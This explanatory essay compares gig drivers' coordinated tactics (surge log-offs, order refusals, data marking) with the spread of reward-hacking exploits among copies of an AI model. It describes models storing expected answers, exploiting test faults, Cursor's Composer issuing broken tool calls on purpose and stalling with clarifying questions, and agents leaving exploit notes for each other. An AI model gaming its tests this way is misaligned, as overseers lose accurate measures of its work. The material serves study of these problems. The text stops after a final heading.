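# How gaming tactics spread: gig workers who share them and AI copies with the same weights

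## Two ways a gaming tactic can spread

Gaming means getting the reward from a rule or measure without producing the result it is meant to reward. Gig workers, who take jobs one at a time through an app, game the software that sets their pay, and AI models game the tests that score their answers. In both settings, a tactic that appears once tends to appear again elsewhere. Workers mostly spread tactics by talking to each other, while copies of one AI model may all have the same tactic from the start because they run on the same learned numbers, called weights.

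*Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) describes how drivers at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, agreed to switch off their apps together shortly before planes landed and wait for fares to rise. Each driver had to hear of the plan, and enough had to go along with it. Suppose, by contrast, that a thousand copies of a coding model are each working on a programming task, and that the automatic test that will check their results has a known kind of fault. If earlier training rewarded the model for using such faults, all thousand copies can use this one without hearing of it from each other.

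### How a platform sets pay

A platform is a company, such as Uber or DoorDash, whose app assigns, prices and rates work. In Uber's early years in Britain, drivers could work out how their pay was set, because the fare was based on the trip's distance and duration and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Uber replaced that rule in London in early 2023. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that under the new rule the passenger's price and the driver's fee vary independently, and that software computes both from the pick-up and drop-off locations, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid.

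Binns and colleagues could study the change only because 258 drivers used their data protection rights to obtain their own records, which covered about 1.5 million trips. In the year after the switch, Uber's cut reached 50% on some trips, and a driver could no longer predict the pay for a trip from similar trips under the old rule. One driver's trips are a small sample for inferring such a rule. Drivers who compare notes have more data, which is one reason knowledge of the algorithm, and of ways around it, spreads by word of mouth.

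The most relevant part of this system is surge pricing, an automatic fare increase when ride requests exceed available drivers. Uber says it sets the increase separately for each zone, so high demand in one part of a city doesn't raise prices in another, and updates it constantly as riders and drivers come and go. The calculation also uses forecasts, and staff sometimes cap the increase, for instance in a major emergency. Drivers see the surging areas on a map in shades from light orange to dark red. According to Uber's *How surge pricing works*, the offer shows a multiplier on the standard rate, an added amount or an upfront fare that includes the surge, depending on the city.

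The fare depends partly on the number of available drivers, which the drivers control. A driver who switches off the app is no longer counted, even if he is still sitting in the airport lot. In an invented example, a zone has 50 waiting drivers and 40 people who want a ride. If one driver logs off, 49 remain and the fare stays the same. If 20 log off, 30 remain for 40 riders, so the software registers a shortage and raises the fare. The 20 then switch the app back on and collect the higher fare. No driver can carry out this joint log-off alone. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) works out conditions under which dynamic pricing gives drivers a reason to create shortages together. The word "gaming" is open to dispute, because the drivers at Reagan National were unhappy with their pay and could equally be described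 as withholding their labour until the price was acceptable.

### Weights, policies and runs

An AI model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, has about a trillion of them. Together, the weights w fix a policy, the rule that gives the probability π_w(a | s) that the model takes action a in situation s. The situation includes the instructions, any files the model has opened and everything it has done so far on the task. A copy is one running instance of the model, and a run is one attempt by one copy at one task.

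In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt many tasks, a verifier determines which answers earn reward, and training shifts the weights to make the rewarded actions more probable. The verifier may be another model or an ordinary program. For coding tasks it is often a set of tests, which covers only some of the inputs the code could receive. If the tests cover three inputs, code that stores the three right answers passes even though it doesn't compute them.

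Reward hacking means earning reward in training, or passing a test, without doing the intended task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on training with programmatic verifiers, attributes the problem to the verifier being an imperfect stand-in for correctness. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) group it with other cases where a score improves but the thing it stands for may not. They cite a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, on leading models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation machinery instead of completing the task. Such cases show that the behaviour occurs but, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out, not how common it is.

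Copies of an AI model with the same weights do not always do the same thing. They work from different inputs, and even on the same input their answers can differ, because a language model builds its answer piece by piece and normally draws each piece at random according to the policy's probabilities. Suppose the policy gives an exploit (a way of gaming that an AI model uses) a probability of 0.2 on a certain task. If a thousand copies do that task, about 200 will use the exploit, though their weights are identical to those of the other 800. On a different task, the same policy may give the same exploit a probability near zero. All the copies share these probabilities, but a check of a few runs can still miss an exploit that every copy is able to use.

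### Do copies share an exploit "instantly"?

When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023, he said of AI systems that "all these copies can learn separately but share their knowledge instantly", as quoted in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He compared them to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. Applied to gaming, this would mean that when one copy discovers a faulty test, all the others can immediately exploit it. Whether this is true depends on how the exploit reaches the other copies, and there are four cases.

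In the first way a tactic can spread, the exploit is already in the model's weights at release, so every copy has it from its first run. Nothing passes between copies, and the company can go from one copy to a million without any of the new ones having to discover the exploit.

A copy may also find an exploit during a run, such as a file with the expected answers. It can use the file for the rest of that run because the finding is now part of the text it is working from. But its weights have not changed, so the finding is lost when the run ends. Hinton's picture is wrong here. A physicist makes this objection in *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews. He argues that today's large language models do not learn while they serve users, and that they learn mostly when a new version is being prepared.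 When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is using saved conversation that the software adds to its input without changing the weights.

The objection holds for discoveries made in use, but copies have the same policy, so when one copy finds a fault, others in the same situation are fairly likely to find it too. A monitor (a person, program or model that checks runs for exploits) could then see the same trick in fifty runs even though no copy had passed anything to another.

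The third case is the one that Hinton describes. The verifier rewards the discovery, training changes the weights accordingly, and the copies receive it with the next set of weights. His own more technical statements make this plain. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, has thousands of identical agents looking at different datasets and pooling what they learn "by averaging their weight changes". In a podcast interview of June 2026, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he went through the steps: each copy works out how it would change its weights to absorb the data it saw, the copies communicate, and all of them then change their weights by the average. If N copies start from weights w, and copy i would change them by Δ_i, the new weights are

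w_new = w + (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_N) / N.

The formula supports a slower spread than the image of the 10,000 people suggests. If one copy in a thousand finds an exploit, averaging shrinks its change to a thousandth of its size, so the other copies each become only slightly more likely to use the exploit. In the next round, a few more runs may contain it. The verifier rewards those too, and the probability can climb each round until the exploit is routine.

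A tactic can also become less common among copies that share weights. The OhmyNews article raises the question of what happens when the signal from one server would raise a weight and the signal from another would lower it. Training routinely adds the signals together, and the sum may well work against the newly discovered tactic. *Wrong the Same Way* finds that shared weights amplify an exploit when the verifier accepts it on many tasks and suppress it when the verifier accepts it on only a few, because the tasks where it is rejected push the same weights the other way.

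New weights can reach running copies within seconds. *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), from the open-source AI group LMSYS, describes a method that sends Kimi K2's weights from the training machines to the running copies in 7.2 seconds, down from 53. All training stops during the transfer, so the copies resume together on the new version. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.53 seconds for sending the same model, in a more precise number format, to four complete replicas.

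But before the transfer, copies must produce the runs, the verifier must score them, and the training machines must compute the change. For a model in public use, this cycle takes hours even where a company has worked hard to shorten it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on its users' reactions. Each cycle takes about five hours. In that time Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. This is a partial exception to the physicist's rule that deployed models do not learn from their users, because Composer changes only between versions, not during a conversation.

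Composer also learned two exploits during training. At first, Cursor's engineers threw out any training example in which the model issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). A broken call therefore let the model avoid a penalty on a task it was likely to fail, and Composer learned to issue broken calls on purpose. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since code it did not write could not lower its reward. In each case, everyone using the affected version got the same weights and so the same habit.

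The last case needs no change in the weights. One copy writes the exploit down and others read it, as when OpenAI's agents saved files of notes for one another during training (Fortune, 2026). This is the closest of the four cases to drivers talking in a parking lot. For the exploit to spread, another copy has to find the note, and reading it has to make that copy likely enough to use the exploit. A note can outlast the run that produced it and can reach copies of a different model, just as a driver for one company can pass a tip to a driver for another.

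One of these cases can lead to the other. A copy finds a fault in one run and leaves a note about it. Other copies read the note and exploit the fault, and the verifier rewards them. After enough rounds of training, the exploit is in the weights, and deleting the note no longer helps.

### How far gaming reaches, and what gives it away

Few studies compare workers with AI copies, but the same two questions apply to both. The first is how far gaming reaches. A joint log-off spreads only as far as drivers can recruit one another, and because surge pricing is local, a shortage at one airport doesn't raise fares for drivers across town. Free riders can also undermine it by staying online and taking the higher fare without giving up any work. An exploit in the weights needs no recruits, and one copy's reward doesn't ordinarily depend on what the other copies do. Its reach depends on how many tasks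 have the fault and how likely the policy is to use the exploit on each. A universal exploit works on most or all tasks and a local one works on only one or a few, so a million copies with a local exploit may do less damage than a handful with a universal one.

The two kinds of spread also differ in how they can be detected. Recruiting leaves traces, because drivers have to tell other drivers, some of them talk to reporters, and a platform's records will show many drivers in one place logging off at once. Copies with an exploit in their weights send no messages to intercept, so a monitor has to find the exploit in individual runs or in totals across many runs. At Cursor, monitoring of totals showed that Composer was editing code less often, and the engineers changed the reward. The correction then reached every copy through a new set of weights, as the exploit had, whereas a platform that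 wants to end joint log-offs has to change its pricing rule or deter drivers one by one. Lyft chose deterrence after the reports from Reagan National, and said that drivers who tampered with surge prices could lose their accounts.

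## Models of drivers who log off or refuse orders together

Whether a driver gains by joining a log-off depends on what the other drivers do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, and Schröder and colleagues begin with a game between two drivers.

### The log-off game

Two drivers are waiting for riders. The expected number of requests, D, lies between 1 and 2, so there is always work for one driver and sometimes for both. If S drivers are online, the fare is

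fare = base, if S ≥ D

fare = base + M × (D − S) / D, if S < D

where M is the maximum surge, which applies when no driver is online. Each driver either stays online or logs off and returns once the fare has risen, quickly enough to accept a rider before the software lowers it again.

If both stay on, there is no shortage, and they share the riders at the base fare. Each expects to earn D/2 × base. If both log off, the surge reaches its maximum, and they return to share the riders at the top fare, for D/2 × (base + M) each. If only one logs off, the fare rises part of the way. The driver who stayed on is certain of a rider at this fare, while the other comes back to whatever demand is left and expects only D − 1 times the fare. Either driver can be the one who logs off, which makes four outcomes in all. With a base fare of $10, the expected earnings are:

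| Demand D and maximum surge M | Both on, each | One off: driver who logs off | One off: driver who stays on | Both off, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1.2, M = $5 | $6.00 | $2.17 | $10.83 | $9.00 |
| D = 1.5, M = $10 | $7.50 | $6.67 | $13.33 | $15.00 |
| D = 1.9, M = $10 | $9.50 | $13.26 | $14.74 | $19.00 |

With demand of 1.2 and a maximum surge of $5, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma. Logging off together would raise their earnings from $6 to $9 each. But each driver earns more by staying on, whether the other logs off ($10.83 against $9) or stays on ($6 against $2.17), so both stay on.

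Demand of 1.5 and a maximum surge of $10 produce a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions. Each driver's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Logging off earns a driver more than staying on if the other is off ($15 against $13.33) and less if the other is on ($6.67 against $7.50). Both drivers logging off and both staying on are therefore stable outcomes, and Schröder and colleagues conclude that trust between the drivers determines which occurs. With these payoffs, logging off has the higher expected value if a driver thinks the other is more than one-third likely to log off too.

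When demand is 1.9, each driver does better by logging off whatever the other does, so trust no longer matters. There is nearly one rider for each driver, so a driver who logs off alone risks little and still earns $13.26 instead of $9.50.

Rearranging the payoffs gives the boundaries between these three regimes. Logging off is the better reply to a driver who is off when

M / base > D(2 − D) / ((D − 1)² + 1),

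and the better reply to a driver who is on when

M / base > D(2 − D) / (2(D − 1)²).

With a base fare of $10 and demand of 1.5, drivers face a prisoner's dilemma when the surge is below $6 and a stag hunt when it is between $6 and $15. Above $15, logging off requires no trust. This upper boundary rises to $120, twelve times the base fare, when demand is 1.2, and falls to $1.17 when demand is 1.9. So the balance of riders and drivers matters much more than the size of the surge, and the tactic is easiest to start when drivers are already almost scarce.

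### Riders who leave when the fare rises

So far the riders pay whatever the app asks. Schröder and colleagues also let demand fall as the fare rises, according to

D′ = D × (1 − δ × (fare − base)),

where δ measures how sensitive riders are to price. Take δ = 0.025, so that each extra dollar drives away 2.5% of the riders, and let the app calculate the surge from the original demand. In the stag hunt above, two drivers who log off together now earn $11.25 each instead of $15, because a quarter of the riders have gone. A driver who stays on while the other is off still earns $13.33. Staying on is now the better choice in every case, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma.

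With demand of 1.9, the same sensitivity leads to a partial shortage, in which exactly one of the two drivers logs off. A driver who logs off alone earns $9.95, more than the $9.50 from staying on with the other. But once one driver is off, the other earns more by staying on ($14.74) than by logging off too ($14.25). Across the conditions that Schröder and colleagues examined, the region in which both drivers log off shrinks as riders become more sensitive to price.

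A cap on surge fares can therefore lead more drivers to log off. Uber limited the surge at Reagan National after the first reports of log-offs there. If the cap in the last example falls from $10 to $5, fewer riders leave at the top fare, and the second driver earns slightly more by logging off ($12.47) than by staying on ($12.37), so both drivers log off. Schröder and colleagues warn that a cap is not an effective response and may make shortages more likely where riders are very sensitive to price. They suggest more public transport, which gives riders an alternative, or shared rides, which reduce the number of drivers needed.

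Airport parking lots hold many more than two drivers, so Schröder and colleagues also simulated a day with 160 drivers at one location and two ride requests a minute. For most of the day, the surge starts when fewer than 60 idle drivers are online. Round trips take about 30 minutes, which keeps about 60 drivers busy and leaves 100 idle, so more than 40 of them have to log off before the fare rises. The simulated drivers do this repeatedly, producing short fare spikes like the ones at Reagan National. The researchers then looked for this pattern in fares from 137 locations. At rush hour in the simulation, trips take up to an hour, drivers become scarce, and the fare stays high without any log-offs.

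The simulation gives no evidence that 160 real drivers would cooperate. Each simulated driver follows a rule that maximizes the group's earnings, and logs off only when enough others are willing to. None stays online to profit while the others log off. To keep earnings roughly equal, each driver also stays off for at most 20 minutes and must then serve a rider before logging off again. Real drivers would have to agree on such a rule and enforce it.

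### Refusing orders: the #DeclineNow campaign

Drivers can also push up pay without leaving the app. DoorDash, which makes about two thirds of food deliveries in the United States, offers each order to a driver, who may decline it. In 2019 two DoorDash drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started #DeclineNow, a campaign in Facebook groups that asked drivers to decline every order below $7. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) describes their reasoning. Working Washington, a workers' group, had calculated that drivers lost money on nearly a third of orders after basic expenses. The organizers had also noticed that when a driver declined an order, it seemed to go to another driver for slightly more pay, such as an extra $0.25.

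If the drivers were right about the software, refusing an order raises the pay for that order only. A driver who declines alone gives up work, and the next driver offered the order earns a quarter more. The tactic makes sense only if other drivers also refuse orders and he is offered some of those at the higher pay.

Sigg and colleagues modeled this mathematically. One order arrives each minute, and a delivery takes 30 minutes and costs the driver $3.60 in fuel and maintenance. Each order initially pays $4 and goes to a random idle driver. Participants in the campaign decline it until the pay reaches $7, while other drivers accept any order. Each refusal adds $0.25 to the pay and sends the order to a random idle driver again, possibly the one who just refused it.

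It takes 12 refusals to get from $4 to $7. For a participant to deliver the order, all 12 of those offers and the 13th as well must go to participants, because anyone else would have accepted. If participants make up a share q of the idle drivers, the probability of this is

q¹³.

When half of the idle drivers are participants, the chance is 1 in 8,192. At 90% it is about 1 in 4, and at 99% about 7 in 8. The campaign also raises pay for the drivers who ignore it. These free riders get an average of $4.25 an order when half of the idle drivers are participants, and $5.14 at 90%. After costs, $5.14 leaves a profit of $1.54 instead of 40 cents.

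### Why average pay rises while participants can lose

Sigg and colleagues prove that the campaign raises the average earnings of all drivers, however few take part. In their model, refusals never lose an order, because customers do not cancel and the 13 offers take no time. Drivers therefore deliver as many orders as before, at the same cost and for more money. The platform pays the extra money, but the average does not show which drivers receive it.

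Thirty drivers are enough to deliver every order in the model, since one order arrives each minute and each takes 30 minutes. More than 30 means an oversupply of labour. Take 100 drivers, of whom 50 join the campaign. The 50 outsiders can handle all the orders themselves, and they accept them long before the pay reaches $7. Solving the model's equations for this case gives participants a profit of about 5 cents an hour and free riders about $1.15. Without the campaign, each of the 100 would make 24 cents. The average has more than doubled, to about 60 cents, and the people who brought this about are worse off than before. (The sums are tiny because 100 drivers are sharing 60 badly paid orders an hour.)

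By contrast, participants gain when there are 40 drivers and 20 of them join. The 20 outsiders can deliver at most 20 of the 30 orders that arrive every half hour. That leaves at least 10 for participants, who collect the full $7 for each and make a profit of at least $3.40 an hour, against 60 cents without the campaign. Half of the drivers join in both examples, but here there are fewer than 30 outsiders, so some orders have to go to participants.

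If there are fewer than 30 drivers in total, free riders gain nothing and a participant earns $6 an hour more than an outsider. This is the model's most favourable result for the campaign, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that the app offers an order to the same driver 13 times in a row until it pays $7. The model implies this because, with so few drivers, at most one is idle when an order arrives. Levy and Kanelopoulos believed that the raise went to another driver. Pay may also rise much more slowly in practice. Sigg and colleagues quote James Farrar, an activist for gig workers, on a delivery for the British company Deliveroo whose pay rose from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes of refusals. A driver who waits that long for an extra £3 has lost several other deliveries, and the customer may have cancelled by then.

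Oversupply is common in gig work, so Sigg and colleagues suggest that participants work in shifts. If 80 of 100 drivers participate and all work at the same time, each participant makes about $1.20 an hour in the model. If they divide into four shifts, only 20 participants and 20 outsiders are on the road at once, as in the example with 40 drivers, and each participant makes at least $3.40. Shifts require much closer coordination than declining orders, which a driver can do alone, because 60 people have to stay at home when they could be working.

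The conclusions also hold when the app offers an order only to the drivers nearby. In simulations where it considers ten idle drivers at a time, a smaller group is enough to make taking part worthwhile, probably because nearly all of ten randomly picked drivers will sometimes be participants.

The evidence from practice is weak. In a test that drivers organized through a Facebook group, those who accepted every order grossed $12.41 an hour, and those who declined the low-paying ones grossed $21.15. Sigg and colleagues take this as support for the strategy. However, a driver who declines bad orders and waits for good ones may earn more even if refusals never raise the pay offered for an order. Separating the two effects would require following declined orders to see what the next driver was offered.

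### Critical mass on platforms that learn from data

In these models, surge pricing and DoorDash's offers follow fixed rules. On platforms that instead train a model on their users' data, for instance to tag freelancers' résumés with skills, a much smaller group can have an effect. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues studied how large the group has to be. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) traces the older idea of a critical mass to the sociologists Marwell and Oliver, who argued that collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to start.

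Hardt and colleagues give the term an exact meaning. A share α of the users changes its data according to an agreed strategy, and S(α) is the resulting success, from 0 to 1. The critical mass for a target S* is the smallest α for which some strategy achieves S(α) ≥ S*. In their main example, the members put an inconspicuous mark in their data and attach the label they want, so that the trained model will give this label to anything with the mark. If the platform's model makes the best possible use of its data, then

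S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary users whose data already contain the mark, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those data favour some other label. When Δ is 1, a group of about 1% of users is enough for a 90% success rate if one ordinary user in 1,000 has the mark by chance, and 0.01% is enough if one in 100,000 does.

The researchers tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, training a language model more than 2,000 times to predict up to ten skills from the text. Members of the group inserted a rare dash after every 20 words and changed the label to the skill they wanted. Altering fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés, under 0.5%, reliably controlled the prediction for any résumé with the dash. Real users often can't change labels, and a group that only added the dash had to be larger. Its members, who already had the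 desired label, needed to make up about 10% of the résumés with that label, or 1% to 5% of the whole set. Even then, they could get the skill onto the list of predictions but not consistently into first place.

A small group succeeds here because nobody else uses the mark. The model learns what the dash means almost entirely from the group's résumés, and the other 99.5% have little effect. By contrast, every driver who stays online lowers the surge fare. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of this line of research, *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, draws the same contrast and concludes that workers have little or no leverage over matching systems, such as those for ride-hailing, when there is a surplus of labour.

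Free riding remains a problem even so. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of it in 1965, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places the research on algorithms in that tradition. Hardt and colleagues add it to their model in a simple way. Joining costs each member c, and an outsider gets a fraction γ of the benefit for free. Joining is then worthwhile if S(α) − c > γS(α), which is the same as

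S(α) > c / (1 − γ).

If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half of the benefit, everyone has a reason to join once the group's success passes 0.4, and the group then sustains itself. Until then, someone has to pay early members or persuade them to join at a loss. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, success would have to reach 2, which is impossible, so no group sustains itself at any size.

### Mistakes and rival groups

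Hardt and colleagues assume that all members carry out the strategy perfectly. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), Karan, Vincent and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who make mistakes, such as using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. For a group making up 0.5% of users, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% when many members got both the character and the label wrong. Mistakes in the character alone did much less damage.

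A group of 0.25% of users with a 10% error rate did better than a group of 0.5% with a 40% error rate, even though the larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of all users against 0.225%). So the members who make mistakes weaken the group's effect, probably because their résumés teach the model to associate similar marks with other labels. An organizer can therefore do better by instructing a few people well than by recruiting many in a hurry.

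Rival groups can do even more harm, and may do it without knowing. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups marked their résumés with different rare characters to obtain different labels. Each group succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but in some cases success dropped to about 25% when both acted at once. This happened because the program that splits text into pieces for the language model treated the two characters as identical, so the groups were in effect using the same mark to seek different labels. Two other characters, which the program could tell apart, caused no such conflict. Neither group could have predicted this without access to the platform's model.

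*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups. Four groups of 1% each count as one group of 4% if they attach the same label to the same mark. If they use unrelated marks, each has only the strength of its 1%. If they attach different labels to the same mark, the theory no longer guarantees success to any of them. A group needs to know how large the others are and what they are doing to calculate its guarantee precisely. With less information, it can assume the worst about them and calculate a weaker guarantee.

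### The platform's reply

Most of these models leave out a platform that notices the tactic and responds. In the two-driver game, the pricing formula never changes, and the drivers always get back online before the fare falls. A platform could remove that advantage by waiting a few minutes before raising the fare, or by still counting drivers who have just logged off. In the simulation with 160 drivers, the fare reacts at once, so each driver who returns lowers it for the next.

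Platforms design their pay rules with strategic drivers in mind. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) show that multiplying fares during a surge does not give drivers the right incentives when busy and quiet periods alternate, because trips of different lengths take up different amounts of valuable surge time. Their paper informed Uber's switch from multiplying fares to adding a surge amount. They consider how an individual driver maximizes his earnings, but a group can still exploit a rule that no driver can exploit alone. In the stag hunt above, a driver who logs off alone loses 83 cents, while two who log off together double their earnings.

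*Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (Tripathy, Bai and Heese) analyses drivers who coordinate so that some of them go offline and trigger surge pricing. In *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023), the platform expects this and sets its prices and drivers' pay accordingly. This is closer to reality, where the company can change its formula at any time and drivers have to work out the new one from the offers they receive.

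A platform that learns from data can respond by changing how it trains its model. According to Battiloro and colleagues, *Crowding Out The Noise* found that differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, can make collective action less successful. It may be simpler to delete the group's signal before training. The group in the résumé experiment was powerful because almost no one else used its dash, which also makes the dash easy to find. An engineer who noticed a hundred résumés with the same odd character after every 20 words could remove it.

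## Models of an exploit in weights that many copies share

In the models of log-offs and refused orders, each driver makes a choice, and the outcome depends on how many others make the same choice. Models of training instead track how each round of rewards changes the probability that a shared policy gives to an exploit.

### One training step

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four parts. Copies of the model make a group of attempts at the same task. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, here 1 or 0. The software calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. One update then changes the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. DeepSeek used this method, group relative policy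 optimization, for its R1 model.

If the verifier rewards a share q of the group, the formula in Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives

advantage of a rewarded run = √((1 − q) / q)

advantage of an unrewarded run = −√(q / (1 − q)).

Suppose that eight runs attempt a hard programming task. Seven try honestly and fail, and the eighth passes by storing the expected answers. Then q is 1/8, the exploit's advantage is √7, or +2.65, and each of the other runs gets −0.38. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives +2.47.) If six of the seven honest runs had solved the task, the exploit and the six solutions would each have had +0.38, and the one failure would have had −2.65. An exploit's advantage is therefore largest on tasks that the model can't yet do.

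In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw this when they trained a small model on mathematics problems. Other language models served as verifiers, and some accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer. The researchers had planted such exploits in the model beforehand. Exploits took hold in 12 of 21 training runs on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, and in none on easy problems, which it solved about 76% of the time. Exploits have a smaller advantage on easy problems, and they become more common only if the verifier accepts them more often than the average answer in their group. One verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, which is above the original model's success rate on hard problems but below its rate on easy ones.

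The update also affects tasks outside the group, because the same weights handle every task. In *Wrong the Same Way*, this carry-over vanished when each task had its own parameters.

New weights can reach the copies within seconds, but large systems do not always keep every copy on the same version. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports experiments in which the copies received new weights either after every update or after every eight. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that runs several versions side by side. A long run finishes on the weights it started with, and the system limits how old those weights can be. So an exploit in the newest weights reaches all the copies in training within a few updates.

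### How training finds a rare exploit

An exploit that the policy tries in 1% of runs appears at least once in 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, of groups of eight runs. Training produces many groups at a time. Each round in *Stale but Stable* has 256 tasks with 16 attempts each, or 4,096 runs, so an exploit with a 1% chance would appear about 41 times a round. An exploit with a 1 in 10,000 chance would appear in about a third of the rounds, and about 220 times over all 544 rounds. Someone who tried the model 300 times by hand would have a 3% chance of seeing the rarer exploit.

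An exploit can appear, however, without taking hold. Lyu and colleagues define its exposure as the number of rewarded uses to expect in the first training step:

exposure = runs per step × probability of trying the exploit × probability that the verifier accepts it.

With 256 runs per step, no exploit took hold in the main experiments if its exposure was below 1.92. Before exploits were planted, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 kinds under study, and training a model without planted exploits for 300 steps produced no takeover. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the verifier accepted most often in only six of those runs. A company that tests its verifier for faults but doesn't measure what its model tends to try could therefore fix the wrong fault first.

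The threshold of 1.92 may not apply to larger training runs. An update typically averages over all the runs in the step, so 16 times as many runs make a rare exploit appear more reliably but do not make the average push towards it 16 times stronger. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a behaviour with a probability of exactly zero also stays at zero, because training can only reinforce what some run has tried.

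### A toy growth curve

In the simplest model, a policy chooses between an exploit, which always earns reward, and an honest attempt, which always fails. It chooses the exploit with probability p. It is easiest to track the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when p is 50% and about −4.6 when p is 1%.

Within a group, the rewarded runs together have as much positive advantage as the unrewarded runs have negative. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the size of each as √(q(1 − q)) per run in the group. Both raise the exploit's log-odds, since making the honest attempt less probable makes the exploit more probable. In a large group q is close to p, and the equations of Rad and colleagues, with a step size of 1, give

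increase in log-odds per update = √(p(1 − p)).

Starting from 1%, the probability of the exploit grows as follows:

| Updates | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exploit | 1% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 12% | 54% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

The probability of the exploit reaches 50% after roughly 20 updates and 99% after about 20 more. Growth is slow at first because few runs contain the exploit, and slow at the end because few honest failures remain for comparison. In the middle, where growth is fastest, copies eight updates apart can behave very differently. The probability is 12% after 15 updates and 82% after 23.

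Real training usually takes smaller steps, so the number 20 means little by itself, and the effect of the starting point is more informative. With large groups, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs about 200 updates to reach 50%, ten times as many as one that starts at 1%. Small groups slow the early stage much more, because most contain no exploit, and a group in which every run fails produces no update. With groups of eight, an exploit takes about 45 updates on average to go from 1% to 50%, and one that starts a hundred times rarer takes nearly a hundred times as long. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the step at which an exploit took hold was almost exactly inversely proportional to its exposure, which fits the small-group version.

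The toy policy leaves out honest solutions that earn reward. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that when several kinds of correct answer earn reward, the kind most common at the start will eventually crowd out the others. The update depends only on rewards, so the same should hold for an exploit and an honest solution that the verifier accepts equally often. The exploit would then crowd out the honest solution only where it was more common at the start.

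Chance also matters more than one would expect from the smooth curve. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming tasks 325 times, producing over 19 million runs, and recorded the step at which half of the runs were exploiting the tests. When they repeated training with identical settings, models reached this point at different times, and a model that exploited the tests more often at the start sometimes reached it later than one that did so less often. Models reached it sooner when they made more attempts per task, as expected from the comparison of large and small groups.

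They then built a simulator that resembles the toy policy but tracks three behaviours (correct, exploiting and other) on every task and lets results on one task affect the rest. After learning from ten training runs of a small model, it predicted the typical halfway point for a model about seven times larger with an error of 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five training runs of the larger model.

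### Compared with word of mouth

The standard model of social diffusion also gives an S-shaped curve. If x is the share of drivers who know a tactic, and each of them tells β randomly chosen drivers a day, then

growth in x per day = βx(1 − x),

because a share x of those they tell know it already. With β at 1 and 10 informed drivers out of 1,000, half of the drivers know the tactic after about 4.6 days and 99% after about 9.

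The height of the curve means something different in each model. When the social curve is at 12%, 120 of the 1,000 drivers know the tactic and the other 880 cannot use it until someone tells them. When the training curve is at 12%, each of 1,000 copies has a 12% chance of using the exploit whenever it gets a suitable task. If another 1,000 drivers join the platform, the share who know the tactic falls to 6%, but another 1,000 copies would each have the same 12% chance from their first run.

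An exploit develops gradually over training but reaches all updated copies at the same time. By contrast, a tactic that drivers spread by word of mouth can stall where one group has no contact with the next, for instance in another city.

### The same average, a different spread

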